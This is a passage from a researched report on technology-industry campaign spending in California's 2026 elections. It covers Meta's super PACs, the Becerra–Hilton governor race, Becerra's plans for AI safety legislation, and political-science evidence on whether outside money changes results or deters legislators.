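| Other states | Persuade them to adopt California's standards | – |

Hilton's programme was closer to what Meta said it wanted from state politicians. He argued that vague liability and new bureaucracy would drive AI companies away. He cited SB 813 as an example because it proposed an AI commission, which the final law left out.

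Supporting Hilton would still have been a poor investment for a company seeking influence in Sacramento, because no Republican had won a statewide election in California since 2006. META California instead backed a Democrat who promised more regulation than his opponent did.

Sokhansanj saw less difference between the candidates on data centres. Both wanted to make them easier to build, although voters were increasingly opposed. In Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, 87 per cent of voters had backed a moratorium. He thought Becerra was also trying not to drive AI companies out of the state, which depends on tax from their owners' capital gains.

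Hilton thought the industry was partly to blame for this opposition. In an August interview reported by IVN, a political news site, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of destroying public trust with years of warnings about AI.

On 18 September Newsom called for stricter AI safety requirements, but neither candidate would commit to two of them or to any other firm AI safety policy, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra's platform covered more areas than Hilton's, but it mostly described aims and did not specify what an AI developer would have to do before releasing a model, or what would happen if the developer refused.

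#### Where the technology money went after June

Several of Mahan's supporters switched to supporting Becerra. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, and Evan Spiegel, a co-founder of Snap, each gave him $39,200 after the primary. Ron Conway and members of his family gave more than $235,000. Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of the trading app Robinhood, gave $250,000 to an outside committee for Becerra the day after the vote.

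Rich Robinson, a Democratic strategist, told Mission Local that such donors did not want to be "shut out of the Becerra administration." A donor with that motive may or may not agree with the candidate. Employees of Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, also gave Becerra at least $255,000 after the primary.

Hilton also had some technology donors. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, and Baiju Bhatt, Robinhood's other co-founder, each gave him $39,200 around the time of the primary. Brin had given to both Hilton and Mahan. By late May Hilton had more than 20,000 donors, the most of any candidate, and nearly a quarter of them lived outside California.

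The largest outside committees favoured Becerra. The main committee supporting him received $14.05 million from its top contributors, according to the FPPC, and no committee supporting Hilton was large enough to appear in the FPPC's lists. Another committee raised $2.5 million to oppose Hilton, including $1 million from the donor Bill Bloomfield and $750,000 from a committee sponsored by the Democratic Governors Association.

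Becerra won on 3 November with about 66 per cent of the vote to Hilton's 34. His share was the largest for any candidate for governor since Earl Warren in 1946.

### Becerra's plans as governor-elect

CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026) reported the day after the election that Becerra had made few policy commitments. He became more specific about AI two weeks later. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that state agencies and outside experts had developed under his September order. They called for independent oversight of AI developers, enforceable safety standards and state power to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models.

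Becerra called them "a starting point that I will build on." In a statement included in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), he promised to work quickly with the Legislature from January on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority." His campaign platform had claimed California had the nation's strongest AI safety laws. He now said it had the first such law for frontier models but not yet the strongest, and that companies "do not get to grade their own safety."

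These promises go well beyond SB 53 and revive two ideas from SB 1047, outside audits and shutdowns. Becerra's shutdown proposal could go further than SB 1047, which did not give the state a general power to order shutdowns. A state order could not recall an openly published model, so legislators may have to decide whether to regulate publication, the issue behind Meta's opposition to SB 1047.

The recommendations leave important details to legislators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI praised them but noted that they left open who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. He also highlighted a proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, agreed that a company that spends heavily on AI research should count as a "large frontier developer" whatever its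 revenue. That change would matter more to young AI companies than to Meta, which already exceeds the revenue threshold. Newsom's office collected these reactions to promote the recommendations, and its collection does not include the industry's objections.

Becerra's November statement concerned the safety of frontier models, so his platform is still the best guide to his positions on children's products, data centres and jobs. The bills Newsom signed in September made part of its data-centre policy law, but companies are still waiting for the better permitting Becerra offered. He has promised to track AI's effects on wages and employment and to consult state workers before automation changes their roles. He has also left open the possibility of changing taxes and spending if AI transforms the economy quickly.

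Becerra's early appointments offer little evidence about his technology policy. On 18 November he named Miguel Santana, a former manager of city and county agencies in Los Angeles, as his transition team's public partnerships director, according to *Becerra Taps LA Community Organizer Miguel Santana for Transition Team* (2026). Santana's duties include working with local governments. The person Becerra picks to lead the Government Operations Agency will matter more to AI companies, because that agency will choose the state's AI auditors.

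## What the spending achieved

When Xavier Becerra takes office as governor in January 2027, the Legislature will include at least nine newly elected Democrats who had business support, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Meta and other technology donors may have helped some of them win, made sitting legislators more cautious about regulating the industry, turned voters against the industry, or done all three.

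### Statewide totals

Outside groups had spent more than $128 million on legislative races by 29 October 2026, nearly three-quarters more than in 2022, the previous midterm year. Grow California and California Leads together spent $41 million, which Wolffe put at 30 per cent of the total, so the final figure was probably about $137 million. Other groups spent about $96 million, close to the nearly $100 million that all outside groups spent in 2024, so the two new committees account for almost all the growth since then.

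Johnson and Kimelman found that technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to these groups and wholly or partly funded five of the ten committees that spent the most. Technology interests may have supplied only a small share of a partly funded committee's money, so the five committees' combined spending would overstate the industry's role.

Legislative races are cheap compared with ballot measures. In the FPPC's 18 November lists, the largest donors to ballot-measure committees gave $894 million, although the agency counts some gifts more than once. Technology donors also spent widely outside the Legislature. CPA Practice Advisor's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* reported that Chris Larsen and his wife spent $25 million, the second-highest total of the election cycle.

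### Defeat in June, success in November

The first reports on the June primary described it as a failure for the technology industry. Politico's *Big Tech's big flop on primary night* (Mui and DiFeliciantonio, 2026) called it a poor showing for the state's technology billionaires and founders. A day later, the Bloomberg column *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (Smith, 2026) said one loser was "already clear: Big Tech."

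The best-known contests had gone badly for technology donors, though counties were still counting ballots. Matt Mahan had lost the race for governor despite more than $33 million in support. In Silicon Valley, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna won more than 62 per cent of the vote against several opponents, including Ethan Agarwal, an entrepreneur with technology backing.

In the legislative races, by contrast, 11 of the 12 candidates whom California Leads or Grow California supported advanced to November, according to Firstenberg. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the primary "a mixed bag for technology donors" (Madden, 2026, *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election*). He said the donors had put a lot of money into two campaigns that were going badly anyway but had won a significant number of legislative races.

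Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, told Madden that "centrists scored big victories." One of his examples was Scott Wiener, who had done well in the primary for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Wiener had written the frontier-model bills SB 1047 and SB 53, so a "centrist" victory does not always help those who want light AI regulation. Tan also named candidates he liked for their views on housing and public safety.

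By November, most accounts described the spending as a success. Wolffe reported that almost all the Democrats the new committees favoured had won. Political analysts told KQED that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts.

The June and November tallies cannot be combined into a single win rate because Firstenberg counted the candidates of two committees, while Wolffe counted Democrats with business support and gave a minimum. Wolffe's count leaves out the three Republicans California Leads supported, who all lost. Including them and Eric Lucan, the Democrat who lost to Jackie Elward north of San Francisco, the record is at least nine wins and four losses, which is still good but less striking than 11 out of 12.

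### Why a win rate does not measure influence

A committee can have a high win rate without changing any result if it backs candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose each of the 12 candidates had an 80 per cent chance of advancing without help, and the races were independent. At least 11 would advance about 27 per cent of the time, so the result would be unremarkable. If each had only an even chance, it would happen about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the committees' help would be a much better explanation than luck. The tally alone is not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

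The committees probably chose strong candidates. Firstenberg wrote that both relied on sophisticated data and polling and promoted local politicians whom voters already knew. Donors in the race for governor also moved towards likely winners. Rick Caruso, the Los Angeles developer who had supported Mahan, gave Becerra the maximum on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*. Tan, who had given Becerra the maximum four days earlier, said that politics was "a long-term commitment, not a one-cycle effort." Becerra's victory increased the number of winners these donors had supported, but they gave too late to have helped him through the primary.

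In safe Democratic districts, anyone who counts the primary and the general election as separate successes may be counting one victory twice.

Credit is also hard to divide when several donors support the same candidate. In the race for insurance commissioner, Larsen gave about $1 million to a committee sponsored by an environmental group and slightly more to one sponsored by the California Business Roundtable, and both committees supported Ben Allen. Environmentalists, insurers, business leaders and a cryptocurrency executive could all list Allen among their candidates, although they wanted different things from him.

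Total spending on the winner doesn't account for outside spending on opponents. A committee that spends $1 million on a candidate has a much larger advantage when the opponent has no outside support than when unions spend $2 million backing the opponent.

Moderate candidates may also do better for reasons unrelated to money. LSE USAPP (2018), a blog on American politics, reported research in which moderates tended to do better than more extreme candidates in US House elections, even after the researchers accounted for partisanship, incumbency and spending. Most of those races were between a Democrat and a Republican, but moderates may also benefit from Republican votes when two Democrats face each other in California.

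Business groups supported moderate Democrats in California long before Meta formed a committee. Rosenhall's *Rise Of The Business Democrat* reports that one committee had taken in more than $4 million since 2013, nearly a third of it from energy companies such as Chevron and PG&E. It spent the most on five candidates, three of whom won. The new committees did better, but they had much more money, and five races are too few for a firm comparison.

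The spending most plausibly had an effect in Assembly District 67, because the committees opposed the apparent favourite there. Outside spending on the race was more than triple what it was when the seat was last open, according to *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026), an opinion article in CalMatters by the activist Crystal Zermeño. Mark Pulido beat Ada Briceño so narrowly in June that the advertising could have decided the result without persuading many people.

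### What research finds about campaign spending

Political scientists have tried several ways to separate the effect of money from the appeal of the candidates who attract it. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, studied US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so the candidates and district stayed much the same while the spending changed. Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had estimated.

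Field experiments give stronger evidence because researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure contests, where voters can't rely on a party label.

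Television advertising can change opinions, at least briefly. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomize the timing and amount of about $2 million of early advertising in different parts of the state. Gerber and colleagues (2011) found in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that heavy advertising raised Perry's support by several percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. Money spent just before an election may therefore do more than money spent months earlier.

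Advertising also seems to matter more for less prominent offices. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, whose residents were similar but saw different amounts of advertising. The effect was much larger in races for lower statewide offices, such as attorney general and treasurer, than in presidential elections. Advertising worked mainly by persuading voters rather than by bringing more of one party's supporters to the polls.

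The closest research on state legislatures is *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016), which compared states whose bans on independent spending by companies or unions ended after *Citizens United* with states, like California, that had no such ban. The paper associated the ruling with an increase of about four percentage points in Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats, and of ten points or more in several states. These estimates combine the effects of many companies and groups.

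The technology committees spent much of their money on primaries and races between two Democrats, with candidates few voters knew. These studies suggest that spending is most likely to work in such races. The research gives less reason to think the committees' money decided November contests between a Democrat and a Republican. None of the studies measured the effect of a $1 million campaign in a top-two primary, so they cannot show how many seats Meta or Larsen won.

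### What nine legislators could change

Even if outside money elected all nine Democrats, and they joined every Republican in voting no, most bills that the other Democrats supported would still pass easily. Democrats hold about 100 of the 120 seats after November, and an ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

Moderate Democrats could matter more in committees. On a committee of 15 members, a bill needs eight votes, so two or three moderates may be able to demand an amendment or stop it from reaching the floor. Tax bills are also easier to block because they need a two-thirds vote in each house, so a small group of Democrats would have a better chance of stopping a tax on technology companies than a new safety requirement for chatbots.

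The nine have no common voting record yet, and their business support came from industries with different interests. A legislator who agrees with landlords about rent control may still vote to restrict social media. Andrew Acosta, a Democratic consultant, told Politico that Silicon Valley had "zero interest in Sacramento" until a bill threatened it, according to Simple News Channel. He suggested that donors were beginning to pay closer attention to these legislators' votes. If they do, donors may have more influence after the election than they did when choosing whom to support.

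### Whether lawmakers were afraid

Some legislators were worried before the committees had spent much. Simple News Channel reported anxiety in the Capitol over whom the committees might target. It quoted Josh Lowenthal, the Long Beach Democrat who later wrote the under-16 social media law, telling an audience in early February 2026, "It scares the shit out of me." According to the Daily Journal's *Is time running out to regulate artificial intelligence in California?* (2026), Lowenthal said legislators had "one year, two years, three years" before the money became entrenched among elected officials.

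He warned of a "generational" change in membership, which depends on who wins. He also warned that current members would change how they voted to avoid becoming targets.

A donor may not need to spend anything to create that second effect. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can offer to help a politician or threaten to help the opponent. If the politician believes the threat and gives way, the group keeps its money. Campaign records then show little spending even though the group had considerable influence.

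META California fits this pattern in one respect, because its known spending left most of its $20 million unused. But its officers could also have held the money back because they found few races worth entering or were saving for 2028.

Legislators had seen groups spend money to defeat Democrats. In 2024 a union of University of California workers spent $1.2 million opposing Josh Newman, a Democratic state senator from Fullerton, CalMatters reported. He lost his seat to a Republican. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, also spent about $10 million that year against the Democrat Katie Porter, who lost in the primary for the US Senate. Newman represented a competitive district and Porter faced two strong rivals, so the money may not have decided either race, but the losses could still worry legislators.

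In 2026 the best-documented attacks by technology donors were on candidates who had never served in the Legislature, such as Briceño and Jessie Lopez. There was no known case of Meta unseating a legislator for voting to regulate AI. That makes the threat to incumbents less credible, though a member planning to run for an open Senate seat or for Congress might still take it seriously.

#### Votes and amendments

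The Legislature's record in 2026 is evidence against any strong deterrent effect. After Meta funded its committees, members passed stricter rules on chatbots, social media, workplace software and data centres. Whatever he feared in February, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal continued to write bills that could cost Meta money. On 26 August his office announced that two of his social media bills, AB 1709 and AB 2, were close to passing (Office of Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, 2026).

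Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote several of the main AI bills, said in the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) that technology companies were spending millions to stop legislators because legislators had become so good at regulating AI and social media. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, told CalMatters that the companies had to spend so much because "they're on the wrong side of history" and people didn't like them. Both women campaign for regulation and have reason to encourage their allies. Neither reported that a colleague had changed a vote out of fear.

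The spending may still have had a weaker deterrent effect. Legislators may have softened bills before introducing them or decided not to write them, and neither would appear in roll-call votes. They did weaken AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, in 2026, but a software trade group had been lobbying against it since the previous summer. Public anger about data centres and pressure from unions pushed legislators toward stricter regulation. It is impossible to tell from the number of bills that passed how strict they would have been without Meta's money.

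Research on Congress suggests that money affects access more clearly than votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and roll-call votes. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction.

In an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the attendees were campaign donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. The experiment involved direct contributions, which officeholders may welcome more openly than a super PAC's spending, but it suggests that some of what donors receive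 would not show up in a vote count.

### The dispute over buying the Legislature

Critics told Johnson and Kimelman that technology companies were trying to buy the Legislature. The industry replied that it was advocating for itself like any other interest group and wanted to protect innovation from overregulation. The companies also said their spending supported candidates and policies that matched their priorities, Piedmont Exedra reported.

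Robert Singleton, who leads California policy for the Chamber of Progress, told Politico that Uber's expensive ballot fight in 2020 had made other companies reluctant to enter state politics on that scale. He said they changed their approach because of the "mountain of legislation" in Sacramento, Newsom's departure and Congress's inaction.

Meta's spending is comparable to that of other interest groups in several ways. Unions, oil companies and estate agents also try to elect sympathetic legislators, and the union that opposed Senator Newman spent about as much against him as California Leads spent supporting Pulido. It would be inconsistent to call Meta's spending corrupt simply because it is large while treating a union's as ordinary advocacy.

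But the comparison does not address the critics' main concern that a few donors can have more influence over legislators than voters do. Other groups' spending may add to that problem. Union members can also vote out their leaders, whereas Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

The public record contains no evidence that Meta's committees bought votes in the usual sense of trading support for them. The company could gain favourable votes without such a trade by helping to elect people who already agreed with it.

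Outsiders also have trouble tracing companies' influence on particular bills. The Markup (2025) reported that Google had organised opposition to AB 566, a web browser privacy bill, while taking no official position against it. Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 in lobbying that year on several bills, including AB 566, without giving a figure for each. Newsom signed the bill anyway. Official positions would not have revealed Google's role in the dispute, and a researcher might have concluded from the bill's passage that Google had no influence on its text.

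### Public opinion and backlash

Voters had reason to be receptive to a campaign against technology money. In a national Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a 2023 national survey, 72 per cent favoured limits on how much individuals and organisations can spend on political campaigns.

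Those surveys measured opinions but not their effect on votes. Donna Crane, a political strategist who teaches at San José State University, told Madden that there was a lot of scepticism about the industry's political power, but that "we do not have great data" on how voters decide. Wolffe found that voters' distrust of AI and billionaires had not stopped the new committees from winning most of their races.

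Khanna said his victory showed that people did not want technology billionaires telling them whom to elect, but he was also a well-known incumbent in a safe Democratic district. Tom Steyer, whom Khanna supported for governor, lost after spending a fortune of his own money, and Khanna thought voters had held the spending against him. A dislike of large spending can therefore also hurt candidates who want to tax technology companies.

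Elward's Assembly victory is the best California example of a candidate using donors' spending against them. KQED described a postal worker who called across a Petaluma street that he was proud to vote for her. He knew her because she had come to his union meeting and to a "Hell No" rally. He may have disliked billionaires' spending, but she had earned his support in person, through a network that most candidates cannot build in a few months.

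The committees' advertising rarely mentioned AI, so many voters may not have known there was money from the technology industry to object to. Those who did know may have cared more about rent.

#### Resistance outside California

In New York, rival AI interests spent $27 million on a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including one with money from Anthropic, supported Alex Bores, a state legislator. Groups from the other side of the industry opposed him. Micah Lasher won, though no AI company had spent heavily for him. He told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Fortune (2026) reported.

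Bores's defeat may have pleased the companies that opposed him, but Lasher promised to protect children, jobs and the environment from the industry. The result shows that a group can defeat its target without gaining a friendly legislator, and that money from supporters of regulation can attract the same criticism as money from its opponents.

Leading the Future, the industry's national super PAC network, had supported candidates in nearly 30 races by late June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters but had not silenced candidates who wanted safety rules. Candidates can't return a super PAC's advertisements as they can a donation, but some politicians began to avoid money with unpopular associations. Democrats in several states returned donations linked to the data company Palantir, according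 to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026).

#### Proposals for limits and disclosure

Federal court rulings protect super PACs even where the public supports spending limits. In 2024, about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 annual limit on contributions to super PACs, though not on what the committees spend. Supporters hoped the Supreme Court, which has never ruled directly on such limits, would uphold the measure, but a federal judge blocked it in 2025. Unless a higher court decides otherwise, a similar limit in California would probably be blocked too.

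Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court, and people on both sides of the technology dispute complain about gaps in them. Garry's List, Tan's political organisation, criticised the secrecy of lobbying in Sacramento, including how hard it is to find the letters in which lobbyists state their positions on bills. It also noted that nearly 120 organisations had spent at least $1.2 million in a year on travel for legislators. California could require companies to report their lobbying costs for each bill, which would have made Google's work on AB 566 easier to see. Such a rule would help voters and researchers connect election money to legislation, though it would not reduce the amount spent.

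### Evidence that could separate the effects

To estimate how many seats the committees' spending won, researchers would need polls from each district before and after the advertising began, along with the committees' lists of candidates they considered but did not support. If similar candidates did nearly as well without help, the committees mostly picked candidates who would have won anyway. A committee could produce better evidence by sending no mail to a random group of neighbourhoods and comparing the results, though it would have little reason to publish them.

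Researchers could test whether the committees deterred legislators by comparing those planning another campaign with those about to retire, who have less to lose, before and after Meta announced its California committee in August 2025. If only the first group became less willing to support technology bills, fear of the committees would be a plausible reason. The comparison should include abstentions, because a bill needs a majority of all members and a missing vote has the same effect as a no. It should also include early drafts, and bills on other subjects to check whether those members had become more cautious about regulation in general.

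A survey could test for backlash by showing voters the same advertisement with and without a clear statement that Meta paid for it. If the statement reduced support for the candidate, publicity about donors could change close races. Researchers would still need to test whether the effect lasted until people voted.

The nine new Democrats will start building voting records in 2027. Comparing those records with their predecessors' would be misleading if the political climate has changed. A better comparison would be with other new legislators from similar districts who won without the committees' help. Votes on children's products, AI safety and taxes should be counted separately, because a legislator may side with Meta on one issue and against it on another.
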